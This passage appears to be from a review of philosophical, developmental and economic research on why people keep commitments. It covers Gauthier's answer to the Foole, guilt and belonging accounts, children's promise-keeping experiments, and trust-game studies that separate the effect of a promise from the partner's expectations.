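The same arithmetic shows how large a temptation Ben will resist. Suppose defecting pays more than usual today but will pay the usual 5 in later rounds. If *d* is 0.9, defecting loses Ben 18 points of future gains, so he does at least as well by cooperating unless defecting today pays more than 21. If *d* is 0.5, that threshold falls to 5.

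None of this requires a commitment. Ana can predict what Ben will do from his interests and how long they are likely to keep dealing with each other. She doesn't need to promise to retaliate, because once Ben defects in every round, she can do no better than defect herself. An agreement could still help them start cooperating, since if both always defect, neither has a reason to change alone. It would help as it does in the stag hunt, by letting each know what the other will do. But if Ben is moving abroad tomorrow and *d* is zero, the agreement gives him no reason to cooperate today.

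Reputation extends this to people who will never meet again, as long as others hear what they did. An agreement matters somewhat more here, because others can use it to judge what would count as letting Ana down. Still, Ben's reputation depends on what people believe he did, so a false rumour that he broke his word would damage it as much as a true one, and an undiscovered breach would not damage it at all.

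### Gauthier's answer to the Foole

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes discusses a character who would take advantage of this. The Foole, as Hobbes calls him, accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them may be called unjust, but asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable if it serves one's own good. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that keeping a fair agreement can be rational even without the coercive power that Hobbes relied on.

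Gauthier (1986) compares two dispositions in *Morals by agreement*. A "straightforward maximizer", or opportunist, always does whatever is best for himself. A "constrained maximizer", or keeper, is willing to forgo an advantage and do his part in a fair arrangement that benefits everyone, as long as he expects to gain more from it than he would if everyone looked after themselves. A keeper defects against anyone he recognises as an opportunist, but he does his part even if the other person has already done theirs, so Frank could safely help a keeper with her corn.

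If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, keepers would do better than opportunists, because keepers would get 3 points from each other and opportunists would never get more than 1 from anybody. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021), a summary of Gauthier's argument, contrasts this transparent situation with the more realistic "translucent" one, in which people can judge each other's dispositions only imperfectly. Whether keepers still do better then depends on how accurate those judgments are.

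Let *p* be the probability that two keepers recognise each other when they meet. If they do, each gets 3 points, and if they don't, both defect and get 1. Let *q* be the probability that an opportunist manages to exploit a keeper, in which case the opportunist gets 5 and the keeper gets 0. Otherwise both get 1. Two opportunists also get 1 each. If a share *r* of the population are keepers and people meet at random, the average payoffs are:

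- keeper: 1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*
- opportunist: 1 + 4*rq*

The keeper does better when

*p*/*q* > (5 − 1)/(3 − 1) + (1 − *r*)(1 − 0)/(*r*(3 − 1)).

If half the population are keepers, they do better than opportunists only when the rate at which they recognise each other is more than 2.5 times the rate at which opportunists exploit them. If those rates are 80% and 20%, the ratio is 4, and keepers average 1.7 points against 1.4 for opportunists. If they are 60% and 30%, the ratio is only 2, and keepers average 1.45 points against 1.6. The required ratio is higher when keepers are rare, and exceeds 6.5 if they make up less than a tenth of the population. Even if almost everyone is a keeper, the ratio must be more than 2.

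This argument assumes much of what Ana wants to know. It shows that being a keeper is beneficial if other people can already tell keepers from opportunists fairly well, but not how they do so. An opportunist also has strong reason to practise looking like a keeper, which would raise *q*.

In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, the philosopher Maarten Franssen argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to one person joining a population of people who follow fixed rules, not to two rational people who must each choose a disposition when they confront each other. In that case, the share of keepers, which the formula treats as given, would depend on choices that people are still making.

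Gauthier also holds that if it is rational to be a keeper, then a keeper's choices are rational too. The Foole could agree that it is rational to be a keeper but deny that a keeper's choices are always rational, since Sally would still do better by staying at home once Frank has harvested her corn. Frank doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because if Sally really is a keeper, she will come whether or not it is rational for her to do so.

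An actual agreement plays only a small part in Gauthier's account. His keepers respond to whether an arrangement is fair and beneficial and whether others are likely to comply, so two keepers who had never spoken might both carry the table to the top. Talking would help them choose between several fair arrangements. If we define the disposition more narrowly, as keeping agreements one has actually made, then the agreement does matter, because the keeper responds to it. An opportunist could make the same agreement and feel no inclination to keep it.

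### Guilt as a commitment device

The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions can solve problems of this kind. Michael and Pacherie use his idea to explain both why people keep commitments and how others can tell that they will. Someone who expects to feel guilty about cheating is much like someone who has signed a contract with a penalty, except that she suffers the penalty even if nobody finds out. If guilt takes away the equivalent of 3 points from Ben, defecting against a partner who keeps the commitment is worth only 2 to him, so he does better by keeping it too.

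Ana also has to know that Ben is prone to guilt. She may have seen his past behaviour or heard about it from others. Michael and Pacherie speculate that this need may partly explain why emotions often have visible signs that are hard to fake, such as blushing. If so, these signs would provide some of the evidence about character that Gauthier's keepers need. Schelling's hostage might not have to confess to anything if his kidnapper could see that he would never forgive himself for breaking his word.

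Anger can make threats credible in the same way. In another of Michael and Pacherie's examples, Barbara sells umbrellas, and prosecuting a thief would cost her more than an umbrella is worth. A thief who knows this has little reason to fear her warnings unless he also knows she is vindictive enough to prosecute anyway.

If people judge whether others will keep a commitment by the guilt they expect them to feel, children who can't yet foresee guilt should be bad at judging this. Michael and Pacherie therefore expected children to act on commitments several years before they could reliably tell whether other people would honour theirs. They cite a study in which four- and five-year-olds thought someone who had done wrong without getting caught would feel happy, while nine- and ten-year-olds thought the person would feel scared or sad.

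They also cite a 1988 experiment by Mant and Perner, which Michael and colleagues describe in more detail. In the experiment's story, Peter and Fiona talk about going swimming. In one version, they agree to meet at the pool. In the other, they make no agreement because Fiona thinks her parents won't let her go, but her parents do let her, and she goes to find Peter. In both, Peter decides to stay away and Fiona ends up alone and disappointed. Mant and Perner asked children aged five to ten how naughty each character was. Only the oldest group, with an average age of nine and a half, thought Peter was naughtier when he had agreed to come.

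The result fits the expected timetable, but it is indirect evidence about prediction. Mant and Perner asked the children to judge Peter after he had stayed away, not to predict whether he would turn up.

Whether Ben's guilt depends on being bound by a commitment depends on what he would feel guilty about. Michael and Pacherie acknowledge that moral emotions could deter cheating even without an explicit commitment. But Ben may also feel bad about breaking his word, which requires him to believe that he gave it. In that case, the commitment affects what he does through his belief that he made it.

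### Being counted on

Michael and colleagues look for a motive that doesn't depend on promises. In the simplest situation they describe in which a sense of commitment can arise, one person wants something to happen and another person's contribution is crucial to it. The first has a sense that the second is committed to the extent that she expects the contribution for that reason. The second has a sense of being committed to the extent that his belief that she expects it motivates him.

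In one of their examples, Carla is running to catch a lift as the door begins to close, and Victor is standing inside next to the button. She may expect him to hold the door, and he may feel that he ought to, although they have agreed to nothing and may never have met. Even a dog can create this feeling of obligation. When Sam picks up a ball while tidying the living room, his dog Woofer bounds over to play, and Sam feels obliged to throw it.

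The sense of commitment also comes in degrees. Polly has a habit of smoking with Pam on the balcony. She will probably feel more obliged to explain an absence after two or three years of this than after two or three weeks. She may also feel more obliged if Pam has stopped bringing a lighter because Polly always has one, or if Pam has to climb five flights of stairs to get there. Michael reports that he and two colleagues asked people to imagine being in Pam's position. The length of the habit and the effort involved affected how annoyed they would be and how far they thought Polly owed an apology. A strict commitment either exists or does not, so it cannot explain these differences.

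Michael and colleagues suggest that people have a default preference for doing what others expect of them. They cite a 2006 experiment by Dana and colleagues in which participants had $10 to divide with a stranger as they liked, but could instead take $9 and leave before dividing it. Many took the $9, even though a selfish person could have kept the whole $10 and a generous one could have given some of it away. Participants did not do this when they knew that the stranger was unaware of the game and so had no expectations to disappoint.

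If people generally have this preference, expectations and behaviour could reinforce each other. People who often get help come to expect it, and their expectation gives others another reason to help. Ana could then predict what Ben will do without knowing much about his character.

That experiment shows that expectations affect the person who is supposed to help, but not that people become more confident of getting help when they can make their expectations known. Michael and colleagues knew of no direct evidence on this in 2016 and proposed a test. Researchers could offer the stranger a small sum, such as $2, to leave the game before the other player divides the money. If strangers turn down the offer more often when the other player will know about it, they are presumably counting on the pressure that their expectations create.

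On this account, a binding agreement is only one of several things, along with habit, reliance and effort, that can raise expectations and make them harder to ignore. If Ben said "Sure" but is now convinced that Ana has stopped counting on him, he should feel little pressure to stay, although he is still bound. In *Perceiving commitments*, Bonalumi, Michael and Heintz give an account closer to the ordinary idea of a commitment. They hypothesise that people see a commitment wherever one person has led another to rely on her and both know it, even without a promise. By that standard, Polly could be committed to Pam, but Victor is not committed to Carla, because he has done nothing to make her rely on him.

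A partner who stays only because he feels the pressure of expectations is also less dependable than he may seem. The participants who took the $9 gave up a dollar to escape that pressure. Ben might escape it more easily, by not answering when Ana rings to ask if he is still coming.

### The need to belong

In *Joint actions, commitments and the need to belong*, Fernández Castro and Pacherie (2021) propose that people honour commitments mainly because they need to form lasting bonds with others and want to preserve the bonds they have. They accept that obligations, reputation and social emotions also help, but argue that none of these is the most basic motive.

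The main evidence in *Joint Actions, Commitments and Need to Belong* (Fernández Castro, 2018) comes from the ages at which these motives appear. At about three, children begin to distinguish partners who have made a commitment from those who haven't. They don't start trying to improve their reputation until about five, so concern for reputation can't explain what three-year-olds do. Guilt appears by about three, but keeping a commitment to avoid guilt requires foreseeing it, and children can't reliably foresee how guilty they or others would feel until seven or eight.

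Signs of a need for company appear much earlier. By eight weeks, babies smile at people who engage with them, and at six months they prefer a character they have seen helping someone to one getting in the way. Fernández Castro adds that the need to belong could explain the other motives too. People may care about their reputation because it affects who will want to be close to them, and guilt may help them repair a bond only because they already value it.

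The timetable is good evidence against reputation or anticipated guilt as the original motive, but weaker evidence for the need to belong. Babies enjoy company, but this doesn't show that the same desire makes a three-year-old stay in a game she has agreed to play. Some other early motive, such as wanting to do what others expect, might explain her behaviour equally well.

The proposal makes the distinctive prediction that people will be more faithful to long-standing partners and to people who look like promising companions. Fernández Castro cites evidence that repeated interaction and seeing a partner make an effort both strengthen the sense of commitment. In a 2018 study by Székely and Michael, people who saw their partner investing effort stayed longer at an increasingly boring task. But Michael and colleagues would also expect both results, because repetition and effort raise expectations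 too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary how much people value a partner's company while keeping the partner's expectations the same.

If Fernández Castro and Pacherie are right, commitments should be least credible between people who will never see each other again. Such people also have no future dealings to lose. *The Credibility Problem in Human Robot Interaction* suggests that robots pose a similar difficulty, since some of the social motives people have towards each other seem to be missing between people and robots.

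On this account, too, people are moved by something other than being bound, namely the need to belong. If Ben values Ana's friendship, he has a reason to stay on the stairs whether or not he said "Sure". The agreement adds to that reason only because leaving would probably hurt the friendship more once he had agreed to help. And if the friend with the spare concert ticket matters more to him than Ana does, the need to belong would draw him away from the table.

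## Do committed partners resist temptation longer?

Researchers can test fairly directly whether an agreement would keep someone like Ben on the stairs, by having some people commit to a task and then tempting them to leave it. Most of these experiments use children aged between two and six. Young children are useful subjects because they lack some of the other motives that keep adults at a task. Three-year-olds, for example, don't yet show concern for their reputation.

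### Bribes and early rewards

The most direct test comes from Kachel and Tomasello (2019), in *3- and 5-year-old children's adherence to explicit and implicit joint commitments*. They had 192 children play a game in pairs and offered one child in each pair rewards of her own if she opted out. Some pairs had made an explicit joint commitment. Others had only an implicit one, because both children knew they depended on each other. The rest played in parallel. Three-year-olds resisted the bribes more often after an explicit commitment than in parallel play, with the implicit group in between. Five-year-olds resisted more often with either kind of commitment than in parallel play.

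By five, children were more likely to stay even without an explicit agreement, as long as both partners knew that they needed each other. At three, only the explicit commitment clearly helped. But unlike children in parallel play, the explicitly committed children also had a partner who needed them, which may itself have kept them in the game. The implicit pairs are a better comparison, and the three-year-olds in those pairs did not clearly differ from either of the other groups. The groups were also small, with about 16 bribed children of each age in each condition if Kachel and Tomasello divided the 96 pairs evenly.

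Hamann, Warneken and Tomasello (2012), in *Children's Developing Commitments to Joint Goals*, put children in the position of Hume's farmer Sally, who has harvested her own corn and must decide whether to help Frank. Forty-eight children, aged two and a half or three and a half, worked an apparatus in pairs. One child in each pair got her reward early, and her partner could get one only if the first child kept working for no further reward. The older children eagerly kept working. The younger ones did not, although a second experiment confirmed that they understood the task.

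The older children helped less readily when the two had not been collaborating, so general kindness doesn't fully explain their behaviour. But they had made no verbal agreement, and a child who kept working may have wanted to return the help she had just received or to finish what the two had started.

### Adding a promise to the same task

Kanngiesser, Köymen and Tomasello (2017) pointed out in *Young children mostly keep, and expect others to keep, their promises* that earlier experiments had compared children who agreed to collaborate with children who worked individually and agreed to nothing, so any difference could have come from the agreement, the collaboration or both. The researchers gave every child the same task and varied what an adult said before leaving the room.

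The adult pretended to spill a bucket of shredded paper on a carpet and asked the child to help clean it up. After about 15 seconds, a second adult called the first away. Before leaving, the first adult asked children in the promise group several questions, ending with "Do you promise to keep cleaning?" In the control group, she just said she would be back soon. The second adult then sat down at a colourful marble track that jingled and spent a minute trying to lure the child over. She remarked that the track was great, dropped in a marble, turned to the child and praised the track again, and finally asked the child to play. Children scored from 0, for leaving at once, to 5, for still cleaning after the invitation.

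Among 79 children aged three and five, those who had promised scored higher. The difference was significant among the five-year-olds (*p* = 0.005) but just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance among the three-year-olds (*p* = 0.055). In a follow-up with 39 other children, the adult asked "Could you maybe do it?" without using the word "promise". These children also persisted longer than the control group, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the children who had promised.

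The questions might have worked just by reminding the children about the cleaning. So in a third experiment, with 80 new children, the adult either asked directly for a promise or reminded the child that there was something to clean. Children who promised persisted longer than those who were only reminded, at both ages (*p* = 0.048 at three and 0.007 at five).

This is good evidence that promising adds something to a shared task, especially as the control children had also agreed to help at the start. It is less clear what the promise adds. Kanngiesser and colleagues acknowledge that control children may have been unsure whether the adult expected them to carry on, whereas children who had just promised had little reason to doubt it. The score also only ranks the lures, so it doesn't show how attractive an alternative would have to be before most children gave in.

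In other experiments that Kanngiesser and colleagues review, promises had less effect on children under five. In a 2015 study by Heyman and colleagues, five-year-olds in China cheated less at a game after promising to follow the rules, but four-year-olds did not. In a 2002 study by Talwar and colleagues, 47% of three-year-olds lied after promising to tell the truth, compared with 50% of those who had only discussed it. Among four-year-olds, the figures were 67% and 71%. Kanngiesser and colleagues suggest that a cooperative task may give children less incentive to break a promise or demand less self-control.

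### Alone with the sticker dispenser

In both promise groups, one adult was watching and another would soon return. In *From what I want to do to what we decided to do* (Winter and Tomasello, 2024), 160 children aged three and five made their choice alone.

Each child used a machine that dispensed one kind of sticker from its blue side and another from its green side. The experimenter had only one marble left to operate it, although each ball of stickers held enough for everyone. The child named a favourite side, and then one or three other children, who seemed to be on a video call but were prerecorded, chose the opposite side. The experimenter suggested going with the peers' choice. In the agreement condition, the peers agreed and the experimenter got the child to agree too. In the control condition, the peers stayed quiet and the experimenter shrugged and moved on. The peers then left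 the screen, the experimenter left the room, and the child put the marble in.

Five-year-olds were much more likely to take the peers' side if they had agreed to do so (*p* < 0.001). Agreeing made no such difference to the three-year-olds. Conformity can't explain the effect in the older group, because the control children had seen the same peers express the same preference and heard the same suggestion. It also didn't matter whether there were one or three peers.

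The machine then gave every child the wrong stickers, so that children who broke the agreement accidentally fulfilled it. These children complained less than control children who had also followed their own preference (*p* = 0.043). Winter and Tomasello suggest that they may have been less upset because they had at least honoured the agreement, or that they may have felt less entitled to complain. In either case, the agreement seems to have affected some of the children who broke it.

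The three-year-olds' failure seems to conflict with the bribery experiment, in which an explicit commitment did help children of that age. A difference between the tasks may explain this. A bribed child who stayed was continuing a game she was already playing with her partner, whereas a child at the sticker machine had to give up what she wanted in favour of what others wanted. Winter and Tomasello suggest that the sticker task takes more self-control, and that a three-year-old may think "I want this but they want that" where a five-year-old thinks "we decided that".

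### Other reasons to stay

Adults arranged the agreements in the promise and sticker experiments, so the kindest children couldn't select themselves into the agreement group, although refusals could still bias who remained in it. In the sticker experiment, eleven children, nine of them three-year-olds, refused to agree. Winter and Tomasello left these children out of the main analysis but got equivalent results when they included them.

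Children may be obeying the adult rather than keeping faith with their partner. The cleaning experiments can't distinguish the two, because the adult who asks for the promise also receives it. The sticker experiment separates them better. The control children also heard the adult's suggestion, so the suggestion alone can't explain the difference between the groups. But only the agreement group was directly asked to say yes, and the control children may have taken the adult's shrug to mean the choice was theirs.

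Children may also fear blame. Kanngiesser and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish a preference for keeping one's word from a fear of disapproval or a dislike of disappointing people. A child left alone still risks being found out. The experimenter had said she would bring the peers their stickers in an envelope, and Winter and Tomasello accept that this may have influenced the children. The agreement made a difference only at age five, about when children start to manage their reputations. Concern for reputation is less likely to explain why the three-year-olds resisted bribes, although they may have expected their partner to be angry.

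A third possibility is that agreeing changes what a child wants. If a girl who preferred the blue stickers becomes curious about the green ones because the others like them, she isn't resisting temptation when she picks green. Winter and Tomasello mention this possibility but could not rule it out. The children's speed gives it some support, because five-year-olds who had agreed acted much faster than those who had not, and children struggling against a strong desire might hesitate. But we would also expect them to act quickly if the agreement had simply settled which stickers to choose. To test whether their preferences had changed, the experimenter could give each child a second marble afterwards and let her choose stickers just for herself. A child who went back to blue would have kept the agreement against her own preference.

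*The Compass of Commitment* (Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of commitment. In "gritted-teeth" commitment, people force themselves to carry on despite boredom or distraction. In "engaged" commitment, they are so absorbed that they barely notice the alternatives. Kaufmann and colleagues treat these as ends of a spectrum and think people often move between them. Both kinds make people persist, so a partner who needs the help may not mind whether the temptation was resisted or never felt. But someone who stays only because she is enjoying herself has little to keep her there once the enjoyment stops.

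When both partners commit themselves, each may also stay because she now trusts the other to stay. Koomen, Waddington and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this kind of reassurance in *Does promising facilitate children’s delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?* Sixty-six British children aged five and six each sat in front of a treat at home, believing that another child on a video call was doing the same. Each would get a second treat only if neither ate the first before the experimenter came back ten minutes later. The participants made no promises themselves. They waited an average of 403 seconds when the other child promised not to eat his treat, compared with 229 seconds when he said "I think I will eat this cookie". Only 18 of the 66 lasted the full ten minutes.

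The children had more reason to wait if they thought their partner would, much like hunters who will go after a stag only if they trust each other. Koomen and colleagues had no group in which the partner said nothing, so some of the difference may also have arisen because the doubtful remark made children less likely to wait. Reassurance can't explain the results of the cleaning or sticker experiments, since those children could keep their agreement without anyone else's help.

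### When almost everyone leaves

Children who agree to play a game do not always stay in it. Vasil, Provençal and Tomasello, in *Effects of “We”-framing and partner number*, had 96 children aged two and three play over a video link with one or three puppets. The puppets invited each child to play a dull game of choosing whether a block should go in a box, and the child accepted. An experimenter then appeared up to four times with a more exciting toy. The three-year-olds left every game early, and only four of the 48 two-year-olds ever stayed to the end of one. Children abandoned 173 games in total, 131 of them at the first opportunity.

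Vasil and colleagues tested whether children would stay longer if the puppets talked about what "we" were doing instead of what "you" were doing. There were some signs of this among two-year-olds, particularly with three puppets, but no reliable effect among three-year-olds. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a review of research on agreement and moral thinking, describes the findings as mixed and inconclusive, and the evidence for explicit joint commitments as stronger.

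The set-up gave children little reason to stay. The experimenter had told them to come back whenever they liked, and when a child left, the puppets said "Okay, let's go!" and came along. In the second game, after seeing this, three-year-olds left at the first opportunity 44 times out of 46. On Gilbert's view, they might reasonably have thought that their partners were willing to let them go. On the view that people stay because others count on them, the children also had little reason to stay, since the puppets did not seem to be counting on anyone. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how children treat a commitment that a partner wants them to keep.

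### Adults and a partner's effort

Experiments with adults have mostly tested what makes people persist when nobody has promised anything. In *Investing in Commitment*, Székely and Michael used a version of the computer game Snake in which two players steer a snake together to collect apples. The apples appeared more and more slowly, so each round became duller, and participants could end it at any time.

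Before each round, the partner seemed to unlock the game by deciphering either three distorted characters, which took 4 seconds, or twelve, which took 16. In fact an algorithm always played the partner's part. In the first experiment, participants thought that their partner was a person they had met in the waiting area. In the second, they knew it was an algorithm. In the third, they deciphered the characters themselves. Each experiment had 26 participants, who played for the following average times:

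| Who made the effort | High effort | Low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A person, as participants believed** | 85.5 seconds | 78.3 seconds |
| **A known algorithm** | 99.1 seconds | 98.1 seconds |
| **The participant** | 82.7 seconds | 85.3 seconds |

Only the first difference was significant (*p* = 0.023). Participants who thought their partner was human stayed about 9% longer when that partner had worked harder. The second experiment suggests that they were not simply reacting to a longer wait, and the third that they were not trying to make their own earlier effort worthwhile. But an effect in one small group and not in two others is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the groups would be. People who knew that their partner was an algorithm also played at least as long, on average, as those who thought it was human. The experiments therefore show that a human partner's effort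 can affect persistence, but not that people persist longer with human partners than with algorithms.

Chennells and Michael (2018), in *Effort and performance in a cooperative activity*, found a similar effect when carrying on was tiring as well as boring. Their 27 participants had to tap a key faster and faster to make coins appear, and shared the money equally with their partner. When the partner seemed to have worked hard, participants typically continued for 144 seconds, compared with 126 seconds when the partner had not. They also pressed the key more often and collected more coins when the partner seemed to have worked hard.

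Other forms of visible effort seem to matter too. McEllin, Felber and Michael (2023) found in *The fruits of our labour* that people persisted longer for a partner who adapted to them. Much of the effect depended on whether they thought the partner was willing to make the effort to adapt.

*True grit?* (Székely, McEllin and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that people force themselves to concentrate when a partner has worked hard. Participants pressed a key for every digit they saw except 3. People usually slow down after a mistake on this task, perhaps because they are trying to refocus. The preplanned tests found no significant difference between high and low partner effort. An unplanned analysis found more slowing after high effort, but the partner's effort accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation. With 29 participants, the planned tests had only a 69% chance of detecting an effect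 of the expected size. Because the experiment measured concentration and gave nobody a chance to leave, it neither repeats nor contradicts the earlier findings on persistence.

The adults may have stayed because they felt committed, but they may also have been repaying their partner's effort with their own. Székely and colleagues cite later evidence that people prefer to share effort fairly in joint tasks, which makes the second explanation plausible. John Michael is an author of all four papers on adults described here, and Michael Tomasello is an author of five of the papers on children, so independent replications would help. Kanngiesser and colleagues caution that most research on promises comes from large Western societies.

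### Binding force or sense of commitment?

Winter and Tomasello conclude that the five-year-olds kept to their agreement because of its "binding force". Their experiment comes closest to supporting this. In both conditions, the peers would get whichever stickers the child chose, so their dependence on her can't explain why agreeing made a difference. But the agreement also gave the peers a reason to expect the stickers they wanted. If the child didn't want to disappoint them, a sense of commitment would be enough to explain her choice.

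The adult experiments show that people's persistence can vary even when what they have agreed to stays the same. Whatever causes that variation could also affect people who have made an agreement.

The children's own words are suggestive but hard to interpret. In the third cleaning experiment, 21 of the 40 children who had promised mentioned the cleaning when the second adult tried to tempt them away, compared with 6 of the 40 who had only heard a reminder. Most of the 21 said something like "I have to clean this", which sounds like a sense of obligation. But when the adult never used the word "promise", only 6 of 39 children mentioned the cleaning. That was about the same proportion as in the control group, although the children in this version persisted longer. Children can apparently keep an agreement without talking about it as a duty.

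A child who has made an agreement may stay because she believes she is bound by it, or for another reason, such as her partner expecting her to stay. To test whether the agreement itself influences people, an experimenter would have to change what the partner expects while leaving the agreement in place.

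## Is it the commitment that binds, or the partner's expectation?

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, names the two reasons Ben might stay on the stairs after saying "Sure". The commitment-based explanation is that people keep promises because they gave their word, while the expectation-based explanation is that they dislike disappointing someone who now expects them to follow through.

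Both explanations predict that people will cooperate more after promising to, so a rise in cooperation doesn't favour either. Their predictions differ when only the promise or only the expectation is present. If Ben cares about his word, he should stay even if Ana has stopped counting on him. If he cares only about her expectations, he should be just as reluctant to leave when she expects his help because of a neighbour's assurance as when he promised it himself. The experiments with children couldn't separate the two explanations, but economists have tried to with adults playing for money.

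### Guilt in a trust game

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed the expectation-based explanation and tested it in a game for two strangers, A and B. If A chooses Out, each gets $5. If A chooses In, B decides whether to roll a die. If he doesn't roll, he gets $14 and A gets nothing. If he rolls, he gets $10, and A gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case she gets nothing. By rolling, B gives up $4 to raise A's average payoff from nothing to $10. An A who ends up with nothing can't tell whether B chose not to roll or rolled a one, and the two play only once, so B has little to fear from her.

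Suppose A thinks that B will roll with probability *t*. She expects 10*t* dollars on average, and B disappoints her by that amount if he doesn't roll. B doesn't know *t*, but he can guess it. If each dollar of disappointment makes him feel guilt worth *g* dollars, not rolling is worth 14 − 10*gt* to him. He does better by rolling when this is less than 10, so when *gt* exceeds 0.4. If B thinks A is 80% confident in him, he will roll when *g* is above 0.5. If he thinks she is only 40% confident, *g* must be above 1. On this account, a promise affects B only by raising his estimate of *t*.

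Without messages, 44% of Bs chose to roll. When B could first write A a note, 67% did, and the share of pairs in which A chose In and B rolled rose from 20% to 50%. Charness and Dufwenberg also ran a version in which each player got $7 if A chose Out. In the two versions with notes combined, 79% of Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who wrote something else or nothing.

They also asked each B to guess how likely the As thought Bs were to roll. When B could write a note in the $5 version, Bs who rolled guessed 73% on average and those who didn't guessed 45%. A similar gap appeared when nobody could write anything, which a dislike of breaking promises can't explain. Concern for what the experimenters would think doesn't seem to explain the results either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repetition whose results were statistically indistinguishable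 from the original ones.

But the guesses may have followed from the choices. A generous B who was always going to roll may assume that A can see he is generous, and so guess that she expects him to roll. The correlation would then appear even if nobody cared about expectations. The Bs who promised were also the ones whose partners had most reason to expect them to roll, so Charness and Dufwenberg could not tell whether the promise or the expectation moved them.

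### Switching partners

Vanberg separated them by giving some people a partner who had received a promise from somebody else. He ran the experiment with 192 students in Jena, Germany, in groups of 32 who played eight rounds and never met the same person twice. Each round went as follows:

1. The computer paired the students, and each sent the other two short messages. Neither knew yet which of them would have a decision to make.
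2. The computer made one member of each pair the dictator, who would decide for both, and the other the recipient.
3. In half the pairs, the computer replaced the recipient with one from another pair. It told the dictators about this but not the recipients. Dictators with a new recipient could read the messages that person had exchanged with her previous partner, and nearly all of them did.
4. The dictator chose whether to roll. Not rolling gave the dictator €14 and the recipient nothing. Rolling gave the dictator €10 and the recipient a five-in-six chance of €12.
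5. Recipients guessed what their dictator would do, and dictators guessed what their recipient had guessed.

A recipient who had received a promise didn't know whether she still faced the person who made it, so her expectations could not depend on that. The dictator knew this. If dictators care only about recipients' expectations, they should treat a recipient who got a promise from someone else as well as one to whom they made a promise.

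Dictators who had promised to roll did so 73% of the time when they faced the person they had promised, and 54% of the time when they faced someone who had received the same promise from another student. The rate was higher with the original partner in all six sessions. On a scale from 0 to 1, dictators rated their recipients' confidence at 0.80 when they faced the original partner and 0.76 when they faced someone new, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.12).

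Some of the new recipients had received no promise, which allowed another test. Dictators who had made a promise to someone else rated these recipients' confidence at only 0.62, yet they rolled for them 52% of the time, almost as often as for new recipients who had received a promise. So expectations changed with little effect on behaviour.

Kindness and selection can't easily explain the gap between 73% and 54%, because everyone in that comparison had promised to roll and the computer decided at random who kept their partner. Chatting doesn't seem to explain it either. Dictators who had made no promise rolled for their chat partner 52% of the time, about as often as they did for strangers. We would expect this pattern if people treat a promise as creating an obligation to the particular person they promised.

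Vanberg's results don't rule out every role for expectations, however. Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, point out that Vanberg varied expectations only by breaking the link between the person who promised and the person who expected something. People may feel responsible only for expectations they created themselves. Ben might stay because what he said led Ana to count on him, but feel no such pressure if a neighbour had spoken for him. Vanberg's results fit this view as well as they fit the view that Ben cares about his word.

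### One-way promises

In Vanberg's experiment both students wrote messages and either might have become the dictator, whereas in the earlier trust game only B wrote a message and only B decided whether to roll. *Promises and partner-switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2023) applied Vanberg's method to the trust game, with 226 students in Rome playing ten rounds each. B sent A a single message, and A chose In or Out. The computer then took the Bs whose partner had chosen In and paired about half of them with a different A who had also chosen In.

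The table shows how often the person deciding chose to roll in the two experiments.

| | Two-way messages (Jena) | One-way message (Rome) |
|---|---|---|
| **Had promised; same partner** | 73% | 74% |
| **Had promised; new partner, promised by someone else** | 54% | 70% |
| **Had promised; new partner, promised by nobody** | 52% | 59% |
| **Had not promised; same partner** | 52% | 29% |
| **Had not promised; new partner, promised by someone else** | 54% | 31% |
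| **Had not promised; new partner, promised by nobody** | 56% | 39% |

In Rome, people who had made a promise treated a stranger with the same expectations (70%) almost as well as the person they had promised (74%), and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.889). They treated a stranger who had received no promise (59%) significantly worse than the stranger with the same expectations (*p* = 0.036). Both findings favour the expectation-based explanation and reverse Vanberg's results.

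But people kept their promises to the partner who had received them at almost the same rate in both experiments, 73% in one and 74% in the other. The experiments differed in how people treated strangers. A partner like Ana may therefore not notice whether Ben cares about his word or about her expectations, as long as he believes she is still counting on him. The difference would matter to her if he persuaded himself that she wasn't.

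### A promise or an agreement?

Di Bartolomeo and his co-authors suggest that Vanberg's students were keeping agreements. When both players can send messages and either may end up deciding, it is natural for one to offer to roll if the other will, and for the other to accept. People may keep such an agreement for its own sake, but keep a one-way promise mainly because it has raised the other person's expectations. If so, jointness matters, because the commitment-based explanation would hold only for commitments that people make together.

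The same group tested this within Vanberg's own game in *Promises or Agreements?* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues, 2022). They had 192 students exchange messages and sorted the conversations by whether both people had promised to roll or only one. Dictators who had exchanged promises with their recipient rolled 59% of the time, compared with 40% for those the computer had moved to a new recipient, who had exchanged promises with somebody else (*p* = 0.028). When only the dictator had promised, the rates were 43% with the original recipient and 47% with a new one. So a promise changed how dictators treated their partner only if the partner had promised too.

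This is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing whether a joint commitment does more than a personal one. But the figures for unreturned promises come from only 42 and 43 decisions. The researchers also didn't control who returned a promise. A dictator whose partner avoids promising may conclude that the partner would have kept the money, and feel entitled to do the same. This could explain why people kept unreturned promises less often than returned ones.

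It explains the drop from 59% to 40% less well. The new recipients had also promised to roll, though to someone else, so they gave no sign of being less generous. People could still be repaying a promise made to them personally, which would be a form of reciprocity and wouldn't require them to see themselves as parties to anything joint. Two people who promised separately, and each felt grateful for the other's promise, might behave the same way.

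Exchanging promises may also change how people see a partner. Charness, Di Bartolomeo and Papa found that people in a dictator game favoured members of their own group when there were no mutual promises, but that mutual promises eliminated this favouritism. This is roughly what we would expect if people keep commitments because they need to belong, although it would also fit if they simply feel bound by them.

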